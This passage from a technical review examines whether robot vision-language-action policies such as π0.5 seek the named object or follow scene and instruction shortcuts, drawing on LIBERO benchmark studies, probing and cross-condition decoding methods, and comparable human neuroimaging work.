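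| Change | A policy that goes by the scene | A policy that goes by the instruction alone | A policy that seeks the named object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target moved | Old location | Old location | The target |
| Two objects swapped | Old location | Old location | The target |
| Another object requested | Location of the scene's usual target | Requested object's training location | The requested object |

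The *training location* is where an object stood in its own demonstrations. Only the third change separates all three candidates, and only if their predicted locations differ.

A success rate doesn't show which of these locations the gripper went to, so in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded where it first closed. They identified when the gripper command first changed from open to closed and attributed that closure to the nearest object. For tasks without a grasp, such as pushing a plate, they used the first contact.

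A policy can also succeed through a shortcut. One LIBERO-PRO task uses the scene in which policies learned to fetch the cream cheese, but requests the alphabet soup. In Zhang and colleagues' trials, π0.5 succeeded at this task 47 times out of 50, but only 6 times out of 450 in the other nine LIBERO-Object tasks with a new request. The soup in the cream cheese scene stands where it stood when policies learned to fetch it, so a policy can fetch it by returning to that location without looking for soup. So 47 of π0.5's 53 successes on this part of the benchmark come from a task that cannot distinguish a goal from a motor pattern.

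Tests that relocate objects must be interpreted with the same care. LIBERO-Object has only two training locations, each shared by several objects, so a swap can move an object from one to the other. After swaps in five tasks, π0.5 first closed its gripper on the requested object in 42 of 200 trials. In 14 of those 42, the object was at the other training location, so the policy might have reached it by using a shortcut.

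Judging a policy by its first grasp can also underestimate it. When the team moved a bowl by 22.5 cm, π0.5 closed on it first in only 2 of 10 trials but completed the task in 5, so it must have recovered from some wrong starts. The results should therefore include both the first grasp and task completion.

Video of Chen and colleagues' trials shows that when π0.5 failed, it was usually performing the wrong task competently. One annotator watched 381 trials in which the policy faced an altered scene or instruction. In 69 per cent it carried out something from its demonstrations, usually the original task. In 27 per cent it did roughly what the change required, and in the other 4 per cent its behaviour followed no recognisable plan. A second annotator labelled 117 of the trials and agreed with the first in 91 per cent of them about whether the behaviour was familiar.

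### How far the object moves

Zhou and colleagues found that success rates collapse as the target is moved farther from its training location. OpenVLA and π0, an earlier relative of π0.5, never succeeded when the target was moved more than 0.2 units (probably metres). π0.5 still succeeded sometimes at distances up to about 0.4 units. When the team removed a bottle of salad dressing, a policy still reached for where the bottle had been and closed the gripper on nothing.

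Zhang and colleagues measured how distance affected the first grasp. They moved a bowl, a packet of cream cheese and a wine bottle to six new positions each and left the training locations empty. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the gripper first closed on the moved object. OpenVLA-OFT is a later fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, π0-FAST is a variant of π0, and SmolVLA and TurboVLA are VLAs designed to run on modest hardware.

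| Policy | Under 20 cm | 20 to 30 cm | Over 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 100 | 55 | 24 |
| π0-FAST | 80 | 50 | 3 |
| π0 | 42.5 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 2.5 | 5 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

A test that stopped at 20 cm would have given π0.5 a perfect score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a policy may start moving toward the familiar location and correct its path by sight only when the hand is near the object. Chen and colleagues' trials support this. When they swapped two objects and then shifted the wrong one by 10 cm, π0.5 followed it. Following small displacements therefore doesn't show that a policy locates the named object from the start.

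The object and its new position affect the result, as well as the distance from the training location. With the wine bottle 41.5 cm from its training location, π0.5 closed on it first in 7 of 10 trials at one position and in none at another. With the objects from LIBERO-Object, it did so in 16 of 143 trials (11 per cent) at 20 to 30 cm, compared with 55 per cent for the three objects in the table. Reported results should therefore list the positions and objects tested.

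Naming the benchmark does not provide this information. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 73 per cent of trials with new layouts from LIBERO-Plus but in only 9 per cent with the changed positions of LIBERO-PRO, although both benchmarks extend LIBERO.

### Following the scene or the instruction

After a swap, the five policies other than π0.5 first closed the gripper at the requested object's training location in 796 of 800 trials, and never on the object itself. This result doesn't show whether the policies were responding to the scene or the instruction, because either would have led them to the same location.

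To distinguish goals from motor patterns, Zhang and colleagues left each scene unchanged but requested a different object in it. They chose five combinations in which the usual target, the requested object and the requested object's training location were in three different places. The table shows how many first grasps were made at each place.

| Policy | Trials | Usual target of the scene | Requested object's training location | Requested object | Elsewhere |
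|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

The first three policies mostly took a *scene shortcut*, carrying out the task that usually went with the scene, whatever the instruction. The other three mostly took an *instruction shortcut*, using the object's name to choose a place without checking whether the object was there. These three picked out the requested object in only 2 of 600 trials, but an experimenter who only tested whether a new instruction changes the movement would have concluded that they understand instructions.

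One policy can also rely on different cues in different tasks. In LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks take place in the same scene, so the scene doesn't indicate which task to do. When Chen and colleagues changed several parts of an instruction at once, π0.5 carried out another demonstrated task in 21 of 30 trials. In LIBERO-Spatial, each task has its own layout. When they changed only the destination in the instruction, π0.5 nearly always put the bowl in the original place.

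### Why two studies of π0.5 disagree

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, ran a similar test and got a different result. Each of the ten LIBERO-Object scenes contains six objects, and they requested each of the five objects other than the usual target, for a total of 50 combinations. They recorded which object the arm clearly approached or tried to pick up. π0.5 went for the usual target in 86.5 per cent of trials and for the requested object in 13.0 per cent. GR00T-N1.7 and two *world-action models*, which learn to predict how the scene will change as well as how to act, went for the usual target in 96.3 to 98.3 per cent. On a real robot, π0.5 went for the usual target in 80.8 per cent of trials and GR00T-N1.7 in 94.2 per cent.

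Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that the scene determines which movement π0.5 makes, while Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the instruction does. The studies could differ in whether the new instruction reached the policy, which combinations they tested, how they scored the trials, or which version of π0.5 they used.

LIBERO-PRO's released code failed to give policies the changed instructions. Chen and colleagues report that the benchmark writes each changed instruction into a task file, but the evaluation code took the instruction from the file's name, which still contained the original wording. The policy was therefore given the old request and scored on the new one. A policy tested this way fails every new task however well it understands language, and it appears robust to rewording because it never receives the new words. This makes scores from that code unreliable for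 reworded instructions and new tasks, probably including those that Zhou and colleagues published. Scores for moved objects are unaffected because the instruction doesn't change.

Chen and colleagues corrected the fault and then checked that the new tasks were possible by writing a program that read the delivered instruction, looked up the object's true position and picked it up. The program succeeded in 90 of 100 trials on the LIBERO-Object tasks, where π0.5 succeeded in 11 per cent.

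Neither of the conflicting studies seems to have had this fault. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, π0.5 went to where the newly requested object had been during training, a location it could not have selected without receiving the request. Their success rates on three groups of LIBERO-PRO's new tasks were 10.6, 23.4 and 54.8 per cent, close to Chen and colleagues' corrected rates of 11.0, 21.2 and 53.0 per cent. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence reduced π0.5's success on LIBERO-Object from 98.2 to 64.9 per cent, so new text did reach the policy.

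The choice of combinations explains part of the gap. In 20 of Jiang and colleagues' 50 combinations, the requested object and the original target have the same training location. Both shortcuts then lead to the original target, so these trials cannot separate them. Suppose that π0.5 had behaved as it did for Zhang and colleagues. It would have gone to the original target in about 96.5 per cent of trials in those 20 combinations, by one shortcut or the other, and in 18 per cent of trials in the remaining 30. The overall figure would be

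0.4 × 96.5 + 0.6 × 18 ≈ 49 per cent,

which is still far below the 86.5 per cent that Jiang and colleagues observed.

The difference in scoring is unlikely to account for the rest. In the 30 informative combinations, a trip to the requested object's training location would have ended at the requested object or at a third object. Jiang and colleagues counted only 13.0 per cent of trials for the requested object, and 0.5 per cent fell outside their two categories.

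The remaining possibility is that the two studies used different versions of the policy. Zhang and colleagues used the LIBERO checkpoint released by π0.5's developers. Jiang and colleagues used a version fine-tuned on all of LIBERO but did not identify it, and they trained their own versions of policies that had no public one. In LIBERO-Object, the scene and the instruction each identify the task, so the demonstrations do not determine which cue a policy will rely on, and two training runs could produce policies that rely on different cues. This is the most likely explanation, though neither study tested it. Running both versions on the 30 informative combinations and recording the first grasp would show whether it is correct.

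Even Jiang and colleagues' version used the instruction when the scene did not determine the task. In LIBERO-Object, it still completed the original task in 96.6 per cent of trials when random nouns, such as "umbrella", replaced the object names. In LIBERO-Goal, where every task has the same scene, random nouns reduced success from 98.0 to 81.5 per cent, and random sentences reduced it to 11.7 per cent. The requested object could also be identified almost perfectly from the policy's internal activity in scenes where the arm usually went elsewhere.

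### When a policy lacks the skill

A policy may seek the right object and fail because it cannot grasp it, carry it or put it down. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Where, Preserving How*, separate the two problems with a simple identity. If *B* means that the hand gets to the right object and *S* means that it succeeds, then

Pr(*S*) = Pr(*B*) × Pr(*S* | *B*),

because the hand can't succeed without getting there. The first grasps recorded by the team behind *Seeing Is Not Reaching* allow a similar calculation for π0.5 after LIBERO-PRO's position changes.

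| Group of tasks | First grasp or contact was right | Success in those trials | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | 22% | 75% | 17% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 76% | 44% | 33% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 90% | 50% | 45% |

The low score in LIBERO-Object comes mostly from the policy going to the wrong place. In LIBERO-Spatial, most of π0.5's failures came after it had taken hold of the right bowl, so its score there is a poor measure of whether it had identified the target. This is clearer still for SmolVLA, which closed on the right bowl in 89 per cent of LIBERO-Spatial trials but never completed the task.

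However, a policy that grasps the correct object may then fail for reasons other than a lack of skill. It may carry the object to a stored destination because it doesn't represent the rest of the goal. The task may also be impossible in its new arrangement. In six of the 20 LIBERO-Goal and LIBERO-Spatial tasks, no method in the comparison ever succeeded, so those failures can't count as evidence about π0.5 until a scripted program has completed the tasks.

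A wrong first grasp could also reflect a lack of skill, if the policy had never learned to reach the new position. The two shared training locations in LIBERO-Object help to rule this out. Swaps moved the barbecue sauce, the tomato sauce and the milk to a location where π0.5 had learned to pick up other objects, so it could evidently reach that location. Yet it never closed its gripper on any of the three there in 50 trials each. Failure at a location that other objects used in training is therefore easier to interpret than success, which a shortcut might produce.

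A more direct check is to bring the hand to the right object and let the policy take over. *Correcting Where, Preserving How* presents ReGuide, a system that does this without retraining the policy. ReGuide raised success rates on new combinations of familiar elements by up to 57 percentage points in simulation and up to 75 on a real robot. The policies had evidently kept much of their skill at handling objects but were using it in the wrong place. But ReGuide also limits the policy's later movements and sometimes completes the release itself, so not all of the improvement reflects the policy's own skill.

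### Whether newer policies do better

Higher scores on the standard tasks have not brought a comparable improvement on these tests. *Correcting Where, Preserving How* changed one element of a familiar task at a time: the destination, the object or the scene. X-VLA, a policy from 2026, succeeded in 97.6 per cent of the original tasks and 20.6 per cent of the changed ones. GR00T-N1.7 fell from 94.6 to 13.0 per cent. π0.5, the oldest of the three, had the lowest score on the original tasks, at 94.0 per cent, but the highest on the changed ones, at 39.0 per cent. TurboVLA, also from 2026, has a reported success rate of 97.7 per cent on LIBERO, but Zhang and colleagues measured 0.2 per cent on LIBERO-Object after position changes.

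π0.5 follows moved objects much further than π0 does, and additional training can also help a good deal. RSS, a version of π0.5 trained to depend more on the instruction, first closed its gripper on the moved object in 79 per cent of LIBERO-Object trials, compared with 22 per cent for the standard version. When the target had moved by more than 30 cm, however, RSS closed on it first in 46 per cent of trials and completed the task in only 20 per cent.

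### Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

The tests above compare a few specific candidates. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a general score instead. They ask how much better we can predict a policy's actions by assuming that it pursues some goal than by guessing at random. Let *U* be a utility function that expresses the goal, and let π_β be the most random policy that achieves a given average utility, where β sets how strongly it favours better actions. The *maximum entropy goal-directedness* of a policy π towards *U* is

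MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[Σₜ (log π_β(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) − log(1/*n*))],

where *n* is the number of available actions and the average runs over what π actually does. For a single choice, π_β picks action *a* with a probability proportional to exp(β*U*(*a*)).

Suppose a policy's only choice is which of four objects on a table to grasp, and in the training scene it always takes the soup. For the goal of getting the soup, π_β comes to predict this perfectly as β grows, and the score is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The goal of getting whatever stands at the soup's training location also scores 2 bits, because both goals predict the same grasp.

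Now someone swaps the soup with the milk. The policy takes the milk, which stands at the old location, in three-quarters of the trials and the soup in the rest. The score for the old location is

2 + 0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂(0.25/3) ≈ 0.79 bits.

The score for the soup is 0 because random guessing among four objects would also give a quarter. Yet the policy never touched the other two objects, which suggests that the soup's identity had some influence. A utility function that gives some value to the soup and more to the old location scores close to 1.19 bits. The highest score therefore depends on both the scenes and the goals the researcher thought to include.

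Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that an agent's behaviour in known environments only places bounds on what it will do in a new one, even if we assume that it acts on an internal model of the world. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from internal activity. Their argument threatens any claim that a policy simply has a goal. It is less damaging to a comparison between stated candidates, because observers who disagree about what counts as a goal can still agree that the gripper closed on the milk.

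The robot policies π0 and π0.5 behave similarly for different reasons. After a swap, π0 almost always closes its gripper at the old location, and π0.5 usually does. When Zhang and colleagues blocked one route by which the instruction influences the movement, π0.5 closed on the moved object in 64 of 200 trials, up from 29, by a strict count, while π0 still never did. π0.5 had been using information about the object's new position, though its behaviour mostly didn't show it. The block revealed no such information in π0.

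## Decoding the goal from internal activity

Probes are a direct way to look for information that a policy's behaviour doesn't show. They are quick to fit and often very accurate, but a probe can score highly by decoding something other than the goal.

### How to fit a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a policy's activations contain the object it should fetch. The researcher runs the policy *N* times, records *D* activations each time and notes which of *C* objects the instruction requested. The recordings form a table *X* with *N* rows and *D* columns. The labels form a table *Y* with *N* rows and *C* columns, with a 1 in the column of the requested object and 0 elsewhere. A linear probe has a weight for every combination of activation and object, *W*, and a constant for every object, *b*. *Ridge regression* chooses these numbers to minimise

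‖*XW* + **1***b*ᵀ − *Y*‖² + λ‖*W*‖²,

where **1** is a column of *N* ones. The first term is the squared error of the predictions, and the second penalises large weights, with λ setting how strongly. For a new run, the probe computes a score for each object and picks the highest. Jiang and colleagues used this kind of probe, chose λ by cross-validation within the training data and measured accuracy on runs they had held out.

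A probe needs to be tested on held-out data because a layer often has thousands of activations, while the researcher may have only a few dozen runs. A linear probe with more weights than examples can usually fit any labels, even random ones. The held-out data also needs to come from separate runs, because two camera frames from the same reach are nearly identical, and a probe fitted to one will label the other correctly.

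The goal, the scene and the movement are correlated in the training tasks, and using separate runs doesn't remove that correlation. If only one scene has the soup as its target, a probe for "soup" may have learned to recognise that scene. If the soup is always on the left, activations that encode a reach to the left predict the soup perfectly, so the probe would be just as accurate on a policy that only replays movements.

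*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) shows how much differences between scenes can contribute to a probe's score. The study examined MolmoBot, a VLA trained in simulation, and tested its probes on houses that were not used to train them. One probe predicted the target object's position with an *R*² of 0.75, where *R*² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for. But tables differ in height between scenes, so part of this score came from telling the scenes apart. When the team subtracted each scene's average position, *R*² fell to 0.57. For the gripper's position, *R*² was still 0.92 after the same correction.

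### Fit on one condition, test on another

The remedy is *cross-condition decoding*, in which the researcher changes whatever usually accompanies the goal between fitting the probe and testing it.

1. Choose two goals and at least two conditions, such as two arms, two ways of moving or two scenes. Record both goals in every condition.
2. Fit the probe on one condition and check that it works on held-out runs from that condition.
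3. Test the same probe on the other condition without refitting it.
4. Swap the two conditions, repeat the test and report both results.
5. Shuffle the goal labels within each condition and repeat the whole procedure, perhaps a thousand times, to see how often chance alone produces a score as high as the real one.
6. Fit the same kind of probe to a *control task*, in which the labels are arbitrary.

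The fourth step matters because transfer can succeed in only one direction. *Role of the left intraparietal sulcus in the comprehension of action intensity* compared brain activity while people gripped something strongly or weakly with activity while they read about actions of different intensity. No region showed significant transfer when the results were averaged over both directions. However, a probe fitted on gripping and tested on reading succeeded in one frontal region, so a team that tested only that direction might have concluded that gripping and reading share a neural code.

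Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, a study of probes for grammar. They gave each word a random label, used the same label wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict these labels. A probe can succeed at this only by memorising each word's label. They define *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

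To build a control task for a policy, the researcher can give each scene a random label. Suppose the soup is the target in five scenes and the milk in five others, and the activations identify only the scene. A probe will still score 100 per cent on new runs in these scenes. Shuffling the labels run by run lowers the score to 50 per cent, which makes it look as if the activations encode the goal. But if the researcher assigns "soup" and "milk" to the scenes at random, the probe scores 100 per cent again, so its selectivity (the difference between the real and control scores) is zero. Control tasks are most useful when there are too few scenes to hold any out, because in a held-out scene the probe can only guess the random label, whatever the activations encode.

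Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) turned cross-condition decoding into a standard measure in *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex*. Their *cross-condition generalisation performance*, or CCGP, is the average accuracy over different ways of dividing the conditions:

CCGP = (1/*K*) Σₖ accuracy(fit on *F*ₖ, test on *T*ₖ).

Here *K* is the number of divisions, *F*ₖ contains the conditions used for fitting in the *k*th division, and *T*ₖ contains those used for testing. *F*ₖ and *T*ₖ must each include every value of the variable.

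An example with two activations shows how much CCGP can differ from ordinary accuracy. A policy controls two arms and puts soup either in a basket or on a shelf. The table gives the average value of each activation.

| | Basket | Shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Arm A | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Arm B | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |

In each run, random noise shifts both values by up to 0.2 in either direction. A probe fitted on runs from both arms can add the two activations. The sum is at least 0.6 for the basket and at most −0.6 for the shelf, so the probe is right every time on held-out runs. A probe fitted on arm A relies on the first activation and is right every time on arm A. On arm B the first activation is only noise, so the probe is right half the time. A probe fitted on arm B likewise is right half the time on arm A, so CCGP is 50 per cent. The policy has a separate code for each arm and no goal code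 that the two arms share.

If the values for arm B had been (1, 1) and (−1, 1), the first activation would have encoded the goal and the second the arm, and CCGP would have been 100 per cent. If they had been (−1, 0) and (1, 0), the probe would have been wrong every time. A score far below chance means that the activity follows something that reverses between the conditions, as the hand's movement does between normal and reverse pliers.

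A probe can still transfer successfully by using a cue that both conditions share. If both include the instruction "put the soup in the basket", the probe can transfer perfectly by detecting the word "basket". The researcher should therefore word the instruction differently in the two conditions, or convey the goal through the picture in one of them.

### What transfers in the human brain

In monkeys, some premotor neurons fired at the same stage of a grasp with both kinds of pliers. Such results support a *premotor account* of goals, the view that the premotor cortex represents what an action achieves separately from the movements involved, both when we act and when we watch someone else act. Cross-condition decoding can test this account in people. These tests usually use functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen and so combines the activity of very many neurons.

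In *Decoding the neural mechanisms of human tool use*, Gallivan, McLean and colleagues (2013) had 13 people grasp or touch an object made of Lego blocks, using their hand or reverse tongs, which, like the reverse pliers, close when the hand opens. Each person heard which action to perform and then waited 12 seconds before moving. The team fitted classifiers to brain activity from the last four seconds of this wait, when people were planning the action but had not yet begun to move.

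| Region | Hand | Tongs | From one to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premotor cortex | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Posterior and middle intraparietal sulcus | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anterior intraparietal sulcus | Yes | Yes | No |
| Motor cortex | Yes | Yes | No |

"Yes" means that the classifier distinguished grasping from touching more accurately than chance. The intraparietal sulcus is a groove in the parietal cortex. In other regions, the classifier distinguished the two actions only for the hand or only for the tongs.

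The result agrees with the premotor account, but it was not unique to the premotor cortex, since two parietal regions showed it too. It differs from the monkey recordings in one respect, because some neurons in the monkeys' motor cortex also followed the goal. A minority of such neurons could easily go undetected in a signal that averages over so many.

The effects were small, with accuracies of about 55 per cent against a chance level of 50, which makes failures of transfer especially hard to interpret. In motor cortex, decoding for the hand was significantly better than transfer, which is decent evidence for separate codes. Gallivan and colleagues report no such difference for the anterior intraparietal sulcus, so transfer there may have been present but too weak to detect.

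The study also tested whether a shared cue could explain the transfer between hand and tongs, since people heard the same words, "grasp" or "touch", whichever effector they were using. The auditory cortex did show transfer, but earlier in the wait than parietal and premotor cortex, and it had disappeared by the last four seconds. A VLA needs the same check, but it can't rely on timing, because the policy receives the instruction again every time it computes a movement.

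Even so, the objection to the pliers results also applies to the transfer. Grasping closes the tips and touching does not, so a code for closing the tips would transfer just as well as a code for the goal.

Hamilton and Grafton used a different method, *repetition suppression*. A brain region usually responds less when something it represents is repeated, so a smaller response to a repeated goal suggests that the region represents goals. In *Goal Representation in Human Anterior Intraparietal Sulcus* (2006), they showed adults films of a person reaching for objects, with some goals repeated from the previous film and others new. The left anterior intraparietal sulcus responded less to repeated goals, whichever path the hand took. Hamilton and Grafton (2007) explain that the goal here was defined by which object the person took, such as a cookie rather than a computer disk. In terms of the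 soup task, this is evidence that the region encodes the named object, and it may or may not also encode what the person wanted with it.

A further experiment by Hamilton and Grafton went against the premotor account. They showed 31 people a hand taking a wine bottle or a dumbbell with either a precision grip or the whole hand. Repeated goals again reduced the response in the anterior intraparietal sulcus. In the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes part of the human premotor system, the response fell when the grip was repeated rather than the goal. Ortigue, Thompson and colleagues (2009), in *Spatio-Temporal Dynamics of Human Intention Understanding in Temporo-Parietal Cortex*, found a result closer to the premotor account, because repeated intentions reduced the response in both the inferior frontal lobe and the anterior intraparietal sulcus.

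In *Decoding Actions at Different Levels of Abstraction*, Wurm and Lingnau (2015) used classifiers to decode brain activity from people watching films of someone opening or closing bottles and boxes. At the concrete level, a classifier had to tell opening from closing for one particular bottle. At the intermediate level, it had to transfer between a bottle with a cork and one with a screw cap, which people open with different movements. At the abstract level, it had to transfer between bottles and boxes. Classifiers succeeded at the abstract level with activity from occipitotemporal cortex, towards the back and side of the brain, and from inferior parietal cortex. With activity from premotor cortex, they succeeded only at the concrete level.

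This is hard to reconcile with the idea that we understand other people's goals through premotor cortex. It conflicts less with Gallivan and colleagues' findings than it seems to, because their participants planned their own actions, while Wurm and Lingnau's only watched actions. Premotor neurons in monkeys also use largely different codes for acting and watching. So a premotor code could stay the same across effectors when a person acts, but depend on visible details when the person watches.

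*Distinct roles of temporal and frontoparietal cortex in representing actions* varied the medium rather than the movement, presenting actions in films and in sentences. Within each medium, classifiers could identify actions from brain activity in every region the study examined, including premotor cortex. Classifiers trained on one medium transferred to the other only in the left posterior temporal cortex. In the frontal and parietal regions, the data were roughly five to nine times as probable if there was no transfer as if there was some, which is much better evidence of absence than a failure to reach significance.

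Premotor activity generalises widely in some experiments, but not always over goals. *A shared neural code for the physics of actions and object events* trained classifiers on brain activity for sentences about people, such as a boy kicking a box, and tested them on activity for sentences about objects, such as a ball hitting a box. Left premotor cortex was among the regions where this worked. A ball has no goal, so the classifiers must have relied on something else, perhaps the physical event. Researchers who find an activation that generalises well should also test it on cases with no goal.

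The clearest example of transfer across body parts comes from brain electrodes in people with paralysis. In *Hand Knob Area of Premotor Cortex Represents the Whole Body in a Compositional Way*, Willett, Deo and colleagues (2020) recorded from a part of premotor cortex that researchers had associated mainly with the hand, while participants attempted movements of the face, head, arms and legs. The activity had one component for the limb and another for the type of movement. The movement component was similar for matching movements of different limbs, such as closing the hand and curling the toes. In the invented example with two arms, this corresponds to the values (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Imaging also shows a component for the body part used. *Functional versus effector-specific organization of the human posterior parietal cortex* found that, in a region stretching from the hand area of motor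 cortex into premotor cortex, planning a hand movement produced a smaller response after another hand movement than after an eye movement.

Willett and colleagues' result fits the premotor account's claim that the code is partly independent of the effector. But the participants had no object to act on and no outcome to achieve, so high CCGP across limbs can come from a code for a type of movement, such as curling the fingers or toes. Similarly, if a probe transfers between two robot arms that both close a gripper on a can, it may be decoding the closing movement rather than a goal.

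### A requested object that the arm ignores

Jiang and colleagues fitted their probes on the same LIBERO-Object scenes where the arm usually went for the wrong object. They used 60 cases, made up of the 50 replacement requests and the 10 requests for the usual targets. For each case, they averaged the activations over the words of the instruction. The probes identified the requested object with essentially perfect accuracy in π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7, both before and after fine-tuning on these tasks. They identified the scene almost as well.

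The activations came from the words that named the object, so the result is not very surprising. A probe on the text alone would also be perfect. The experiment shows only that the policies did not lose the object's name on the way through the network, which is all that Jiang and colleagues claim.

A second analysis found a change that the probes had missed. The team broke the activations of π0.5 down into 12 components and asked how much of each component's variation the scene or the target explained. If *R*²ₛₜ is the share that both explain together and *R*²ₛ the share that the scene explains alone, the target's own contribution is

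*U*(target) = *R*²ₛₜ − *R*²ₛ,

and the scene's own contribution follows in the same way. After fine-tuning, all 12 components depended more on the scene and less on the target, in every layer they analysed from the second onwards. The probes' accuracy had stayed near its ceiling throughout. A probe needs only a small consistent difference to succeed, so its accuracy is a poor measure of how prominent a variable is.

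The held-out cases differed at most mildly from the probe's training data. Each combination of scene and target occurred once, so a held-out case was a new pairing, but the scene and the sentence could each have appeared in training. The team reports no test on entirely new scenes or wordings, and no control task. They also didn't change the decoded activity to see whether the arm's movement would change with it, so the results don't show whether the policies used that activity.

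A better test uses trials in which the arm goes for an object other than the one requested. The researcher could fit a probe in the action expert on ordinary trials, where the arm goes to the requested object, and then apply it to trials where the request is for the milk but the arm goes for the soup. If the probe outputs "milk", it is picking up the request, whereas "soup" means it is picking up the scene or the upcoming movement.

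### Contact and task phase in MolmoBot

The MolmoBot study moved objects mid-task, which few other studies of VLAs have done. One probe predicted whether the gripper was touching the target, and was right 91.3 per cent of the time in houses it had not seen, compared with 65 per cent for always giving the more common answer. But in a normal attempt, contact comes at a predictable moment, when the gripper is near the object and about to close, so the probe might have been tracking progress through the task rather than contact itself.

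The team therefore made contact happen at the wrong time. They stopped the arm and teleported the object towards the open gripper, one centimetre at a time, until the two touched. In other trials, they moved the object away from a gripper that was holding it. The probe, fitted only on normal attempts, still detected contact with well above chance accuracy. Forcing the gripper closed during the early touches didn't make detection worse, so the probe was not simply reading whether the gripper was open.

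Another probe identified which of four phases the robot was in: reaching, grasping, transporting or placing. It was 92 per cent accurate in the action expert, against 25 per cent by chance. MolmoBot normally receives two camera frames, the present one and one from eight steps earlier. To test what the probe's accuracy depended on, the team gave MolmoBot the present frame twice, so that the arm appeared to have stopped. The probe then tended to classify reaching as grasping, but its output in the other three phases mostly stayed the same.

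The probe's wrong answers about the task may still have described the policy accurately. The share of steps in which MolmoBot commanded a closed gripper rose by 43 percentage points when the arm appeared to pause during a reach. It fell by 68 points when the arm appeared to pause while placing, so the policy tended to let go. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* suggests that the arm stood still in the demonstrations whenever the gripper opened or closed. If so, the policy had learned to treat stillness as a cue to use the gripper. When a probe fails after a shift, it is therefore worth checking whether the policy's behaviour changed in the same direction as the probe's output before concluding that the probe is faulty.

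Both probes were therefore tested under a real shift, and the contact probe held up better than the phase probe. The evidence that the policy uses either variable is weaker. The apparent pause changed both the decoded phase and the gripper commands, but it also changed the policy's input, so it doesn't establish that one caused the other. The team edited activity related to the gripper and the wrist, but not activity related to contact or phase. Neither variable is a goal in any case, since the gripper touches the can whether it is moving it to the basket or the shelf.

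### The missing coin

The CoinRun agents that ran past a relocated coin raise the opposite question of whether the information was there at all. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* that it probably wasn't. They wanted such an agent to ask an expert for help when the coin was not in its usual place, but an anomaly detector monitoring the agent's internal activity showed no tendency to respond to the change.

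They then trained two helpers directly on levels with relocated coins. Each helper chose at every step whether the agent or the expert should act. One took the game image as input, and the other took only the activations in the agent's second-to-last layer. The table gives the share of steps in which each helper chose the expert.

| What the helper received | Coin present | Coin absent |
|---|---|---|
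| The image | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's activations | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The first helper had learned to call the expert when there was a coin. The second called the expert near ledges, where coins often lay, and its calls did not seem to depend on the coin itself. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's activations do not represent the coin.

The inference is plausible but indirect, because nobody fitted a probe for the coin. Calling for help near ledges already worked very well, so weak information about the coin, even if present, could have improved the second helper only a little. The result also covers only one late layer, and earlier layers might encode information about the coin that the network later discards. A direct test would put coins in random places, fit probes for the coin's presence at every layer, and compare them with probes on an untrained network of the same design.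 The helpers did work under the relevant shift. Nobody tested whether the policy uses information about the coin, but that question would arise only if a probe found such information.

### A map inside a language model

A policy can also fail to reach a goal because it represents its surroundings incorrectly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this in GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. The model received a maze as text and had to move to a goal square one step at a time. The researchers fitted a probe to predict, from the model's activations and a square's coordinates, what was in that square: the agent, the goal, a wall, open space or nothing. Applying the probe to every square produced a map.

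The maps were about 70 per cent accurate. They often marked several squares as the goal, but the most likely one was on average less than two steps from the real goal. They showed walls much less clearly than the goal. After the model had reasoned about its move, the accuracy of the maps fell from 75 to 60 per cent, while another probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent. A researcher who probes only after the reasoning may therefore find the next move more easily than the goal.

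These figures come from a two-layer probe. A linear probe reached only 39 per cent on mazes where the two-layer probe reached 76, and Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that the model encodes the maze non-linearly. The comparison doesn't support that, because the linear probe adds a contribution from the activations to one from the coordinates. A change in the activations therefore shifts its score for "goal" by the same amount on every square, so the probe cannot place the goal at the top left of one maze and the bottom right of another, even if the activations encode the goal's row and column linearly. A fairer linear probe would predict the row and column from the activations alone.

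Arghal and colleagues then checked whether moves that were wrong in the real maze were optimal in the maze decoded from the model's internal activity. On average, 58 per cent were. The team concludes that many failures came from an inaccurate representation of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

Even a wrong map would justify some mistakes by chance, so the 58 per cent should be compared with a baseline. On an open grid with the goal up and to the right, two of the four moves are optimal, so an unrelated map would justify about half of all mistakes. In a maze with a single route, it would justify about a quarter. The actual figures were 88 per cent in the most open mazes where the model made mistakes and 37 per cent in the densest, both above this rough baseline. A better baseline would move the decoded goal by the same distance in a random direction and recount, but the team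 doesn't report one.

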